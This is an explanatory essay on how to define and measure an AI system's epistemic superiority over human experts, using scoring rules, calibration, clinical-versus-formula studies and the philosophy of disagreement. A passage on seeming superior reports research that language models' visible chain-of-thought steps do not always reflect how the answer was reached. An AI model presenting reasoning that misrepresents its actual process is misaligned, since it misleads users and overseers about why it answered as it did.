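# Defining and measuring when an AI system is epistemically superior to human experts

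## Credences, correctness and what it is to know better than an expert

An AI system is epistemically superior to human experts on a range of questions if it is better placed than they are to answer those questions correctly ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge and belief). Accounts differ over what "better placed" requires. On one demanding account, the system must be more likely than the experts both to be right and to hold degrees of belief close to the truth. The tools for checking whether a system is superior come from the philosophy of disagreement, weather forecasting and clinical psychology, and many are older than the AI systems people now apply them to.

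Suppose that a radiologist and an AI system examine the same chest CT scan, which shows a small nodule. The radiologist thinks it is benign and puts the chance of cancer at 0.2; the system's output is 0.7. A biopsy would probably settle the matter but carries its own risks, so the physician in charge has to decide which judgment to rely on. This case is invented, but *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025), a philosophical paper on when to rely on AI systems over human experts, cites medical imaging as a field in which such systems work faster than doctors and in some cases more accurately.

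The system is the better judge here if, over scans relevantly like this one, it gives the right answer more often than radiologists like the one in this case. The nodule turning out to be malignant would not be enough to show this, since a coin toss would have had an even chance of giving the same answer. The result also depends on which scans and which radiologists are compared. A system that beats the average radiologist on an archive of clear-cut scans may still be worse than a chest specialist on small nodules.

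Even when a system has been shown to be more accurate overall than a radiologist, how strongly a physician should favor it in a single disagreement depends on how often the two disagree. Suppose that on 1,000 past scans the system's yes-or-no answer was right 900 times and the radiologist's 850 times. When they agreed, they were both right or both wrong, so the whole gap of 50 comes from the scans on which they disagreed. If they disagreed on 100 scans, the system was right on 75 of them and the radiologist on 25, which gives the physician good reason to side with the system. If they disagreed on 200, the system was right on 125 and the radiologist on 75, which is a much weaker reason.

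### Scoring answers and credences

The 0.2 and the 0.7 are credences, or degrees of belief in a statement, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Philosophers dispute whether an AI system believes anything. Lange notes that on some accounts of epistemic authority a source must have beliefs, while on others it need only be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. We can score an AI system without settling this dispute, because scoring uses only a number and an outcome.

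The simplest score is the hit rate, the share of questions someone answers correctly. It doesn't depend on confidence, so a radiologist who says "benign" with a credence of 0.2 in cancer gets the same score as one who says it with a credence of 0.49. The accuracy of credences is a separate quantity, defined as how close they are to the truth, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0.

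The best-known measure of it comes from the US Weather Bureau. When Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, took up the problem, the grading of weather forecasts had been a matter of controversy for more than half a century, in large part because meteorologists could not agree on a scale of goodness. The score that now bears Brier's name is the mean squared distance between credences and truth:

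Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

Here N is the number of statements, pᵢ is the credence in statement i, and xᵢ is 1 if that statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A credence of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the statement is true and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, sixteen times as much, if it is false. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25. On the patient's nodule, the system's 0.7 scores 0.09 if there is cancer and 0.49 if there is none, while the radiologist's 0.2 scores 0.64 and 0.04 respectively. The Brier score is one of several proper scoring rules, under which a person expects to do best by reporting their actual credence.

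Hit rate and Brier score can rank two judges in opposite orders. Suppose the radiologist is right on 80% of scans and always has a credence of 0.8 in the chosen answer, while the system is right on 90% and always has a credence of 0.6. The system has the higher hit rate, but its Brier score is 0.9 × 0.16 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.18. The radiologist's is lower, at 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, so the radiologist has the more accurate credences. On the demanding account, neither is superior.

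The system in this example is poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated credences don't match how often it is right. The radiologist is well calibrated, since 80% of the statements he or she gives a credence of 0.8 are true. The system's answers at 0.6 are right 90% of the time. Anyone who knew that record could read each 0.6 as a 0.9, which would lower the Brier score to 0.09, well below the radiologist's. Credences that score poorly can therefore still contain a good deal of usable information.

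A judge can be well calibrated but lack discrimination, the ability to give true statements higher credences than false ones. If one scan in a hundred shows cancer, a judge who answers 0.01 every time has perfect calibration, a hit rate of 99% and a Brier score of about 0.01, but gives the physician no help in telling which patients have cancer. A judge can also discriminate perfectly and be badly calibrated, for example by answering 0.3 for every malignant nodule and 0.2 for every benign one. Weather forecasters learn to check these qualities separately, as in Wilson's *Verification of probability and ensemble forecasts*, a set of Environment Canada training slides that covers accuracy, reliability (the meteorologists' word for calibration) and discrimination.

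### Superiority, evidence of it, and deference

Philosophers who write about disagreement call someone your epistemic peer if they are as well placed as you are to answer a given question correctly, and your epistemic superior if they are better placed. In *Taking Issue*, a review of Bryan Frances's book *Disagreement*, Matheson and Rivers (2016) report that Frances builds the subject on two questions. The "Better Position Question" is which party to a disagreement is better placed to get the answer right, and the "Disagreement Question" is how a person should react on discovering the disagreement. Frances holds that answering the first is central to answering the second.

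Whether anyone can tell who is better placed is a further question. Lange calls it the problem of identification and separates it from the nature of epistemic authority and the deference people owe to it. An epistemic authority is a source whose superiority over a person gives that person reason to defer to it, that is, to adopt the source's answer or credence because it is the source's. In the hospital, the system may be the better judge of small nodules although nobody has followed enough patients to find out. Or the hospital may have excellent records that establish the system's superiority, and the physician may still wonder whether to adopt the system's 0.7 outright or settle somewhere between 0.2 and 0.7.

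According to the view philosophers call preemptionism, the physician should adopt the AI system's verdict outright, because an authority's verdict replaces one's own reasons. The argument is that if a source has a reliably better track record than you, mixing your own judgment into its verdict can be expected to make the result worse. Lange rejects preemption for AI systems and would treat their outputs as one reason among the user's others. He lists circumstances in which the user should hold back: the case lies outside the domain where people have validated the system, the system shows bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

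An old study gives the track-record argument some support. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* excerpts Melton's study of 543 college freshmen, in which counselors who knew a formula's forecast of a student's grades tended to predict less accurately than the formula alone. The effect was borderline significant and the counselors were graduate students, so the result is suggestive at most, but it is one of a long series of studies comparing experts with mechanical procedures.

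### Formulas against clinicians

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gathered the first of these studies in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He asked whether an expert's informal judgment or a fixed formula better predicts how people will fare. The earliest comparison dated from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess predicted parole outcomes in Illinois by counting how many of 21 unweighted factors were for or against each prisoner. In the figures that Pollock excerpts from Meehl, the tally was right in 76% of the cases where it predicted success, compared with 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. Where it predicted failure, it was right in 69% of cases, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists could also set a case aside as doubtful, which the tally could not. In another study, by Sarbin, counselors predicted the grades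 of 162 freshmen from thick files and an interview, while a clerk entered only high-school rank and an aptitude score into an equation. For men, the equation's predictions correlated with actual grades at 0.45 and the counselors' at 0.35; for women, the two did equally well. Meehl counted 16 to 20 such studies, depending on the criteria for inclusion, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinician or better. He cautioned that nearly all the studies concerned success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis, and that too little was known about how skilled the clinicians were.

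Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), pooled 136 studies of human health and behavior and found mechanical methods about 10% more accurate on average. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that the formula was substantially better in 46% of the comparisons, the two were close in 48%, and the clinician was substantially better in under 6%. That is 63, 65 and 8 of the 136. An earlier summary of the same project, by Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, gives 64, 64 and 8. The counts depend on the threshold for "substantially". Recht sets it at five percentage points, but Grove and Meehl illustrate a substantial difference with hit rates of 60% and 50%. The eight studies that favored the clinicians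 had no obvious feature in common, and the clinicians' experience made little or no difference. In most of the 136 studies the clinician had more information than the formula, and in none did the formula have more.

This is strong evidence about one half of the demanding account. Grove and Meehl included only studies that reported hit rates, correlations between prediction and outcome, or a similar measure. A correlation measures discrimination more than calibration, since adding a constant to every prediction doesn't change it. The studies show that formulas are right at least as often as clinicians in most of the settings researchers tried, but they provide much less evidence about whose credences are closer to the truth.

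Recht thinks the formulas' success is close to inevitable once both sides agree to grade by averages. He argues that a rule that uses only the recorded data must give the same credence to every case with identical data. For each group of such cases, the credence with the lowest Brier score is the share of past cases in which the outcome occurred. If 30 of 100 patients with identical findings had cancer, the best credence is 0.3, which is what an actuarial table gives. As long as the groups are large and the future resembles the past, nobody who uses the same data will do better on average. The argument is sound, but it assumes that both sides have the same data. Most of the clinicians in the meta-analysis had extra data and still did not outperform the formulas, which suggests that they also combined their data rather badly.

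Extra data is still the radiologist's best reason to override the system. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays but has a broken leg this Friday. Anyone who knows about the leg should abandon the 90% estimate. Similarly, the radiologist may know of an old injury, not recorded in the system's input, that left a scar exactly where the nodule appears. Meehl allowed that clinicians can notice such things, but replied, in a passage Recht quotes, that once the clinician has made a definite guess, "we can check up on him actuarially." A hospital could do this by listing every scan on which a radiologist overrode the system for a special reason and counting how often the override was right. If most of the overrides were wrong, the radiologists are treating ordinary cases as exceptions.

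### Why the question matters now

Burgess's tally needed a clerk to fill in 21 boxes, but large language models can process whole patient records, as Recht points out, so a machine might now outdo a professional on many more questions. Philosophers have not settled what follows when a machine does so. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that predictive accuracy cannot make an AI system an expert, because expertise requires understanding. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend the analogy between AI and human experts against Boisseau's objections. On their reading, people who draw the analogy need to claim only that a system can be a source of epistemic authority, not that it is an expert.

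Nick Bostrom proposed a principle of epistemic deference in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that would greatly exceed human cognitive performance in virtually every domain. The EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* presents it as the principle that humanity should defer to a superintelligence "whenever feasible" because its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours. Bostrom himself qualified the claim about its beliefs with "probably" and restricted it to most topics.

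The premise concerns only the chance of being right. A system could satisfy it and still be so badly calibrated that people who acted on its stated confidence came to harm. The principle also goes from superiority to deference without the step of finding out whether the system is superior. For chest scans, that step is laborious but possible, because readings can be checked against biopsy results and whether patients later fall ill. But Bostrom also had in mind the choice of values to give a superintelligence, because people may be mistaken about what they truly want and what is morally right. Each of the 136 studies that Grove and colleagues pooled had a record of correct answers against which to mark both sides, but nobody has such a record for the choice of values.

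## Accounts of epistemic superiority

Some philosophers define epistemic superiority by the chance of being right, others by how much evidence someone has and how well they reason about it. Among people, these definitions mostly apply to the same individuals, since well-informed and careful people tend to be right more often. The definitions give different results for AI systems, which can have excellent records of correct answers without most of the qualities that make a person a good thinker.

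### Being more likely to be right

On the simplest account, you are my epistemic superior on a question if you are more likely than I am to answer it correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) calls such a person a "likelihood superior". Someone with about a 90% chance of answering correctly is the likelihood superior of someone with about an 80% chance. The entry lists factors, taken from Bryan Frances, that help determine this chance, including cognitive ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent, distraction and bias. On this account, they matter only because they affect the chance of being right. If one person has more evidence and the other more ability, these advantages may cancel out, making the two peers.

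Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defines superiority in terms of disagreements instead. You count an advisor as your superior if you think the advisor is more than 50% likely to be right if the two of you disagree. For yes-or-no questions, the same judge is superior under both definitions as long as both are applied to the same set of cases. The judges' hit rates can differ only because of the questions on which they disagree, as in the example of the 1,000 scans, so the judge with the higher hit rate must also be right in most of the disagreements.

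The 50% mark works only for questions with two possible answers. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two students, Janice and Danny, review the math problems on which they disagreed. Each was right 40% of the time, and both were wrong the remaining 20%. If Janice had been right 45% of the time and Danny 35%, she would be more likely than him to be right in a disagreement, but her chance would still be below 50%. Medical diagnosis is often like this, because a physician and an AI system can name different diseases when the patient has a third. In such cases, it makes sense to compare the two parties' chances of being right with each other rather than with 50%.

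The estimate also depends on whether a person makes it before or after considering their own opinion on the question. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, you think that you and Taylor are equally likely to judge correctly whether global warming is happening, because she knows the expert consensus about as well as you do. This makes her your peer before you consider your own opinion. But you are already very sure that global warming is happening. If Taylor denied it, you would put the chance that you were right and she was wrong at over 95%, so you would then count her as your inferior on this question.

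Elga thinks people should set aside their own reasoning about a disputed question when they judge an advisor. He imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races but never learn the results. At the start, each regards the other as an equally good judge. If one friend were entitled, in each disagreement, to be 70% confident that she was right, she could become extremely confident from the disagreements alone that she had the better record. Elga considers this absurd. A panel of radiologists would make the same mistake if they tested an AI system by marking it wrong whenever it contradicted them.

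On Elga's view, you may use anything you know about the circumstances of a disagreement to judge who is more likely to be mistaken. If your friend reasons poorly in hot weather, and you expect him to be the mistaken one in 80% of your hot-day disagreements, then on a hot day you should be 80% confident that he is the one who is wrong, however good his overall record. Similarly, an AI system could be superior to radiologists in general but inferior to them on scans from one make of machine.

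Setting aside the disputed reasoning sometimes leaves very little for judging who is more reliable. In Elga's example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and most matters connected with it, including souls and rights. He argues that if Ann sets aside her views on all these questions, there is no fact about how reliable she takes Beth to be on them. Beth could still be more likely to be right, but Ann has no way to estimate whether she is.

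Frances (2012), in *Discovering Disagreeing Epistemic Peers and Superiors*, describes a much stronger kind of superior, who has all of your evidence and much more, is smarter than you, and has investigated the matter for longer. You would say that she is much more likely than you to be right. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers widely agree that an epistemic inferior should move toward the superior's opinion. Frances offers a counterexample in which two hundred people add up a list of two-digit numbers in one minute. You get 540, and so do 191 others. Your best friend, who is obviously much better at arithmetic than anyone else in the group, gets 530 and sticks to it after seeing everyone's answers. Frances thinks you can reasonably keep your confidence in 540.

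He seems to be right about this, and the likelihood account can explain why. The friend is more likely than any other single participant to add up correctly, but not more likely to be right than 192 people who worked separately and got the same answer. The same applies when comparing AI systems with experts. If three radiologists are each right on 80% of scans and make their mistakes independently, the majority of them is right on 89.6%. An AI system that is right on 85% would be superior to each radiologist but inferior to the three together. Radiologists who trained in similar ways share some of their mistakes, so a real majority would gain less, but "superior to human experts" can still mean either superior to each expert or superior to a group of them.

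### Better evidence and better reasoning

Kelly's *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* sorts epistemic advantages into two classes. The first is familiarity with the evidence and arguments, which a person can gain by having more of them or by studying the same material more carefully. The second is general epistemic virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. Two people are peers on a question if they are equal in both respects. Someone with an advantage in either, and no compensating disadvantage, is in a superior position. These definitions do not mention how likely each person is to be right. Kelly notes that a person's virtues vary with the subject, since someone who is objective about other people's work may be hopeless at judging their own. How large a difference has to be before it counts depends on the context, as it does when we say that two people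 are the same height.

Hardly anyone has an epistemic peer if the definition is read strictly. King (2012), in *Disagreement*, divides the definition into a same-evidence condition and a dispositional condition, which requires both parties to be equally disposed to respond to the evidence appropriately. In his example, Mike and Keith are veteran metaphysicians with similar training who have both published a good deal on the same problem and often discussed it with each other. They fail the same-evidence condition because each knows some arguments that the other doesn't. To meet it, they would have to be like King's Peter and David, who read the same books and articles, attend the same conferences and log their hours of study until the logs match. If experiences and intuitions count as evidence, the condition is even harder to meet, because describing an intuition to someone doesn't give them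 that intuition.

King is writing about peers, but his argument also makes superiority harder to judge. When two parties have different evidence, each usually has something the other lacks. The radiologist may know the patient's history, while the system may have learned from far more scans than any radiologist will ever see. Listing their advantages doesn't show which is better placed to judge unless the advantages are also weighted. King thinks it is often unclear which of two people is better placed, and that this is itself a reason for some doubt about one's own opinion.

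The comparisons of clinicians with formulas are a harder test for this account. The clinicians were trained and intelligent, and they usually had more information than the formulas, which have no thoughtfulness. By Kelly's list, the clinicians were usually superior, yet the formulas mostly did about as well or better.

A defender of the account could plausibly reply that a formula has the better dispositions in King's sense because it responds to its evidence more consistently than a clinician does. But the main reason to believe this is that the formulas were right so often with so little information, so the defender is using the hit rate to decide who has the better dispositions. Elga makes a similar point about his own definition. It would be odd to call a friend your peer, however intelligent, honest and well informed, if you think the friend is more likely than you to be mistaken when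 you disagree.

Evidence and reasoning are still useful signs of superiority when no track record exists. A patient choosing between two doctors rarely knows how often each is right, and can reasonably judge them by their training and how carefully they examine people. But we learned to interpret these signs by observing people. An AI system that writes fluently and mentions every relevant consideration may be wrong much more or much less often than a person who does the same.

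### Experts and authorities

"Expert", "authority" and "superior" differ in meaning, although writers on AI often conflate them. Alvin Goldman's truth-based account measures expertise by how much of the truth about a field someone possesses. As Lange presents this account, experts must cross an absolute threshold and be superior in their field to most people in the community. Lange treats authority as relative to a particular person. A paramedic on a remote island may not know enough medicine to be an expert but still be the medical authority for everyone else who lives there. Two equally good cardiologists are both experts, but neither is an authority for the other.

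So a system can be superior to the experts without being an expert. If economists were right 52% of the time about whether a recession will begin within two years, and an AI system were right 58% of the time, the system would be superior to them on that question, but neither would be an expert by a demanding threshold. A system could also be an expert without being superior, if it knew enough medicine to cross the threshold but every specialist knew more. Lange places Goldman among the philosophers who hold that an epistemic authority must also have beliefs and be able to communicate the reasons for its judgments. On that view, a system without beliefs can't be an authority, however often it is right.

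Lange prefers Christoph Jäger's definition. For A to be an epistemic authority for a person S in some field, A must be in a "substantially advanced epistemic position" compared with S. S must also correctly believe that A is able and prepared to help S reach S's epistemic goals in that field because of this advantage. The definition is relative to a time and a particular goal. Jäger gives no figure for "substantially", which makes the definition hard to apply when a study finds a gap of two or three percentage points.

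Suppose a company has built but not released a diagnostic system that is right far more often than any physician. The system is in a substantially advanced position, but under the definition it is not an authority for a patient who has never heard of it, because the patient has no beliefs about it and gets no help from it. After release it might become one without any change in its accuracy. Authority therefore requires both superiority and someone who recognizes that superiority and can make use of it.

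The reference to a goal is also useful. One patient may want to know whether a nodule is malignant, while another may want to understand why it formed. A system that gives only a verdict and a number might be an authority for the first patient but no help to the second.

### Being right and having accurate credences

None of these definitions specifies how close a superior's credences have to be to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that two people disagree, in an extended sense, when they merely have different levels of confidence in a claim. But it treats the better-placed person as the one who is better able to judge correctly whether the claim is true.

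Elga comes nearer to a standard for credences with what he calls an expert, which is a different thing from Goldman's. You treat a weather forecaster as an expert about rain if, on learning that her credence in rain is 0.6, you would make yours 0.6 as well. In symbols, with P for your own probabilities and x for any credence the advisor might have:

P(rain | the advisor's credence in rain is x) = x

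Treating someone in this way means deferring to both her information and her judgment. It stops being reasonable if she is drunk, or if you know something that she doesn't. Suppose you have secretly been seeding the clouds, and the forecaster, who doesn't know this, has a credence in rain of 0.05. You should then adopt the credence she would have if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls an advisor whom you treat like this a guru. He thinks that experts and gurus are both rare, because you should stop deferring to a forecaster if, for example, she becomes confident that it will rain eggplants.

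An advisor can fail Elga's test while being right more often than anyone else. If you know that only 80% of the statements to which she gives a credence of 0.99 are true, and you know nothing else about the matter, your own credence on hearing "0.99" should be about 0.8, so you can't simply adopt hers.

The demanding account of superiority adds a requirement about credences to the requirement about answers. An AI system is epistemically superior to human experts on a range of questions if and only if it meets two conditions:

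- Correctness condition: the system is more likely than the experts to be correct.
- Credence condition: the system is more likely than the experts to hold accurate credences.

An overconfident system can meet the correctness condition but fail the credence condition. Suppose a system and an expert answer the same long series of yes-or-no questions. The system is right on 80% of them and always has a credence of 0.99 in its answer. The expert is right on 75% and always has a credence of 0.75. The system meets the correctness condition because it is right more often. Its Brier score is 0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.9801, or about 0.196. The expert's is 0.75 × 0.0625 + 0.25 × 0.5625 = 0.1875, which is better because lower scores are better. If the accuracy of credences is measured by average Brier score, the system fails the credence condition and is not superior.

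However, "more likely to hold accurate credences" could also mean that the system's credence is closer to the truth more often than the expert's. When the system is right, its credence is 0.01 away from the truth, and the expert's is at least 0.25 away. When the system is wrong, its credence is 0.99 away, and the expert's is at most 0.75 away. The system is therefore closer on the 80% of questions it gets right, so it meets both conditions on this reading. Another reading compares how often their credences fall within a fixed distance of the truth, in which case the verdict depends on the distance chosen.

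| Measure | System | Expert | Who does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 75% | System |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.196 | 0.1875 | Expert |
| Share of questions on which this party's credence is closer to the truth | 80% | 20% | System |
| Share of credences within 0.2 of the truth | 80% | 0% | System |
| Share of credences within 0.8 of the truth | 80% | 100% | Expert |

Counting how often the system is closer to the truth makes the credence condition very easy to meet. If one party is always more confident than the other, it is closer on exactly the questions it answers correctly. A system that is right on 60% of questions and always gives its answers a credence of 0.99 is therefore closer, on 60% of questions, than an expert who is right on 90% and always gives a credence of 0.9. Yet the system's Brier score is 0.392 and the expert's is 0.09, where lower is better.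 Any system that is more confident than the experts and right more than half the time would pass. The credence condition would then fail in its main purpose, which is to restrain overconfidence, and the verdict on such a system would depend on the hit rate alone.

A second difficulty with counting is that it can rank judges in a cycle. Suppose judges A, B and C assign credences to three true statements. A's credences are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, B's are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, and C's are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. A is closer to the truth than B on two of the three statements, B is closer than C on two, and C is closer than A on two. If being closer more often made a judge superior, each judge would be superior to one of the others and inferior to the remaining one. Average scores can't produce such a cycle, and all three judges here have the same Brier score.

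Counting how often each credence is nearer the truth is still the right method for a few purposes, such as a contest that gives a point to whoever is nearer on each question. But people mostly want credences in order to decide what to do, and then the size of the errors matters. For example, a physician may be able to treat a patient at once or first order a test that settles the diagnosis. If the test carries a loss of 1 unit and a wrong treatment a loss of 10, the test is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 0.1. A physician who trusts the system's credence of 0.99 never orders the test, is wrong on 20% of patients and loses 2 units per patient on average. One who relies on the expert's 0.75 always orders it and loses 1. For decisions like this one, the average score is the better reading of the credence condition, although no single score fits every pattern of losses.

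On that reading, the system in the example is not superior on its own. It would be superior when combined with a person who knew its record and replaced each 0.99 with 0.8, which would lower the Brier score to 0.16.

### Whether accuracy is enough

Some philosophers think that no amount of accuracy, in answers or in credences, would give an AI system the standing of a human expert. *Experts or Authorities?*, by Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine, requires experts to have understanding. It takes this requirement from virtue epistemology, a family of theories that explain knowledge by the abilities and character of the knower. It adds that AI systems don't manifest the intellectual abilities that expertise requires. According to *New Publication*, a notice from the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, the three think AI systems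 can hold only a weak authority, and only in certain contexts.

Understanding, which this objection requires, is a plausible condition for expertise but a much less plausible one for superiority on a given range of questions. A pocket calculator understands nothing, and the three philosophers would no doubt agree that it is strange to call it an expert in arithmetic. But it is more likely than any accountant to get a long division right, so it is hard to deny that it is superior on questions of that kind.

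Understanding affects accuracy, and the likelihood account can accommodate those effects. A physician who understands a disease can deal with an unusual patient, and can often tell when a case is outside their competence. If an AI system can't do these things because it lacks understanding, it will do worse on unusual cases, and a test that includes such cases will show this. The system might then be superior on routine scans but inferior on the full range that a hospital sees. Such a test doesn't measure the value of understanding for its own sake or for explaining a diagnosis to a patient. Those are separate goals, and Jäger's definition allows for them because it makes authority relative to a goal.

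The same three philosophers also argue that when a person successfully makes an AI system his or her own, the two form a hybrid agent, which can be both an expert and an authority. They hold that questions about trust should be about this hybrid, not the system alone. The proposal fits the overconfident system fairly well, since a person who knows its record can correct its credences. But each hybrid has to be tested to find out whether it is more accurate than the system within it. The counselors in Melton's study, for instance, seem to have done worse with the formula's forecasts than the formula did alone.

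In medicine, the objection is that AI doesn't provide causal knowledge. Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2026), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, start from the view that medical practice gets its authority from the scientific method behind it. They argue that medical AI uses a different method, which supplies statistically accurate correlations, while medicine also seeks empirically grounded causes. They conclude that as long as medicine seeks such causes, AI can't be an epistemic authority there and should be treated as one of the tools doctors use.

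This is most convincing for questions about treatment. A system can use correlations to judge whether a nodule is malignant, because it doesn't need to know why malignant nodules look as they do. But whether a patient would live longer with surgery than without it depends on what surgery causes. Correlations can be badly misleading here, because surgeons tend to operate on patients who are strong enough to survive the operation. The surgical question still has a correct answer, which researchers can estimate with randomized trials. A system that knew only correlations would presumably do badly on such questions, and so would fail the correctness condition for them even without a separate rule about causes.

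Causal knowledge also helps in judging how long a system's good record will last. Suppose a system has learned that patients X-rayed with the portable machine are sicker, which is true as long as staff use that machine for patients too ill to leave their beds. If the hospital starts using it for everyone, the system will begin to overestimate risks, and no one could have predicted this from its earlier record alone. A physician who knows why the machine was linked to sicker patients would expect the change. This is a good reason to state the conditions under which a system has proved superior and to check again when they change, but it doesn't show that the system wasn't superior while those conditions held.

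Eloïse Boisseau rejects the comparison between AI systems and human experts altogether. In *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, a talk at the Collège de France, she complains that people "unscrupulously" present such systems as capable of making decisions or issuing diagnoses. One can accept her complaint and still compare the two. A thermometer doesn't diagnose fever, but a nurse can test whether it is a better guide to a child's temperature than the back of her hand. Comparing AI systems with experts only requires that both give answers that someone can score.

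Majszak and Sartori, in their reply to Boisseau, suggest that AI may be a new kind of case in which "scientific instrument" and "expert" don't exclude each other. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, had already observed that AI shares features with both scientific instruments and scientific experts, and he argues that the principles that entitle scientists to rely on it are philosophically new. A system seems hard to classify if it can answer follow-up questions, unlike a thermometer, but can't be held responsible for its answers. The definition of superiority doesn't depend on which label one chooses.

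Rico Hauswald's functionalist view answers all these objections most directly. As Lange describes it, superiority makes something an epistemic authority, whether or not it has beliefs or intends to tell anyone anything. Lange supports the view by arguing that some AI systems already seem to serve as epistemic authorities, so we should reject any account that makes this impossible. The argument is weaker than it looks, because an opponent can describe people's use of these systems as reliance on a good instrument. The case for functionalism is stronger for superiority than for authority. If two sources would give a person the same answers and credences on every question in some range, it is difficult to see how one could be better placed than the other to get those questions right.

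People may have reasons other than accuracy for preferring a human source. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, describes a widely held view that modern scientists, who depend on work they can't check themselves, need to trust their collaborators and not merely rely on them. On this view, trust is possible only between agents whom others can hold accountable. If this view is right, scientists could have reason to withhold trust from a system that is superior to their colleagues in every measurable respect.

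### Being superior and seeming superior

Philosophers of disagreement write mostly about people whom someone believes to be superior. Frances defines a "recognized" superior and says that for his purposes it doesn't matter whether the recognition is correct. Elga likewise starts from the advisor you consider a peer, because misleading evidence can make it reasonable to think a wise advisor foolish. This suits their question of what a person should believe given an honest estimate of someone else. But a hospital considering an AI system needs to know whether its estimate of the system is correct.

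Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik (2025) argue that someone has expert authority only if the non-expert public appraises that person as an expert. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, replies that the public is not equipped to adjudicate disagreements between experts. Both views may be partly right. The public's opinion affects whether an advisor can do any good, since people ignore advice they don't trust. But if superiority depended on public appraisal, a company could make its system superior to physicians by advertising, even though advertising can't make the system's answers more accurate.

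Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, suggest one way AI systems come to seem superior. Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer, and users often see these steps or a summary of them. The steps look like a person reasoning, with phrases about weighing evidence and revising assumptions, but studies have found that they don't always reflect the process that led to the answer. In Lack and colleagues' account, this human appearance makes the system look like something one could defer to, and people then defer if they also think it knows more than they do. They warn that users may then infer general competence from success at one narrow task.

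Their argument is largely conceptual, and some of the evidence they cite is open to other explanations. They report that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI-written search summaries click through to check the source. That could reflect misplaced deference, but it could equally mean that most people had questions too trivial to check. They also cite stronger evidence from other research, which found that the mere presence of an explanation can make people trust a system even when its content is random. If so, people's trust in a system's reasoning can be a very poor guide to whether the system is superior.

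Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026) summarizes research by Virginia Leavell, which found that experts who over-amplify an AI system's outputs risk creating illusions of certainty, while those who adjust how they present the outputs preserve their own authority. An audience may therefore mistake a credence of 0.7 for a settled fact because of how an expert presented it, rather than because of an error in the system.

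Published research has also contributed to AI systems' reputation for surpassing clinicians. Lack and colleagues cite a systematic review of studies that claimed this. Only a tiny fraction of the studies had a design that could support the claim, and many of those had a high risk of bias or reported their methods poorly. Some of the systems may well have been better than the clinicians, but their reputation spread before anyone had adequate evidence for it.

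## How the accuracy of credences is scored and compared

The Brier score squares the distance between each credence and the truth. The unsquared distance, called absolute error, is simpler. A credence of 0.7 scores 0.3 if the statement is true and 0.7 if it is false. But absolute error rewards exaggeration, because reporting a more extreme credence than one holds lowers the expected error.

### Why a score must be proper

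Suppose a radiologist has a credence of p in cancer and reports q. Her expected Brier score, by her own lights, is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Her choice of q makes no difference to the second term, and the first is zero only when q = p. She therefore expects her best score from an honest report. Her expected absolute error is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q

If a forecaster's credence p is above 0.5, her expected absolute error falls as the credence she reports, q, rises, so her best report is 1. With a credence of 0.7, she expects an absolute error of 0.42 if she is honest and 0.30 if she claims to be certain.

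A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting a credence other than their own, and strictly proper if doing so always worsens it. The Brier score is strictly proper, while absolute error is improper.

Absolute error gives bad rankings even when forecasters report their actual credences. This matters for AI systems because a computer program may be unable to report anything else, while a human expert can, as DeGroot (1987) points out in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*. Suppose two systems are each right on 60% of yes-or-no questions, and one always has a credence of 0.6 in its answer while the other always has 0.99. The overconfident system has the lower absolute error (0.402 against 0.48) but a much worse Brier score (0.392 against 0.24). Developers also train AI systems on scores, which they call loss functions,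 and the mathematics is the same, as *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) observes. Training a system to minimize absolute error would push its credences toward 0 and 1.

Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives an even stranger case. Someone will draw one ball at random from an urn that holds a red, a green and a blue ball. One person has a credence of 0 in each color, although one of them must come up. Another has the sensible credence of 1/3 in each. Whichever ball is drawn, the absolute errors add up to 1 for the first person and 4/3 for the second, so the absurd credences score better. The squared errors add up to 1 and 2/3, so under that measure the sensible credences score better.

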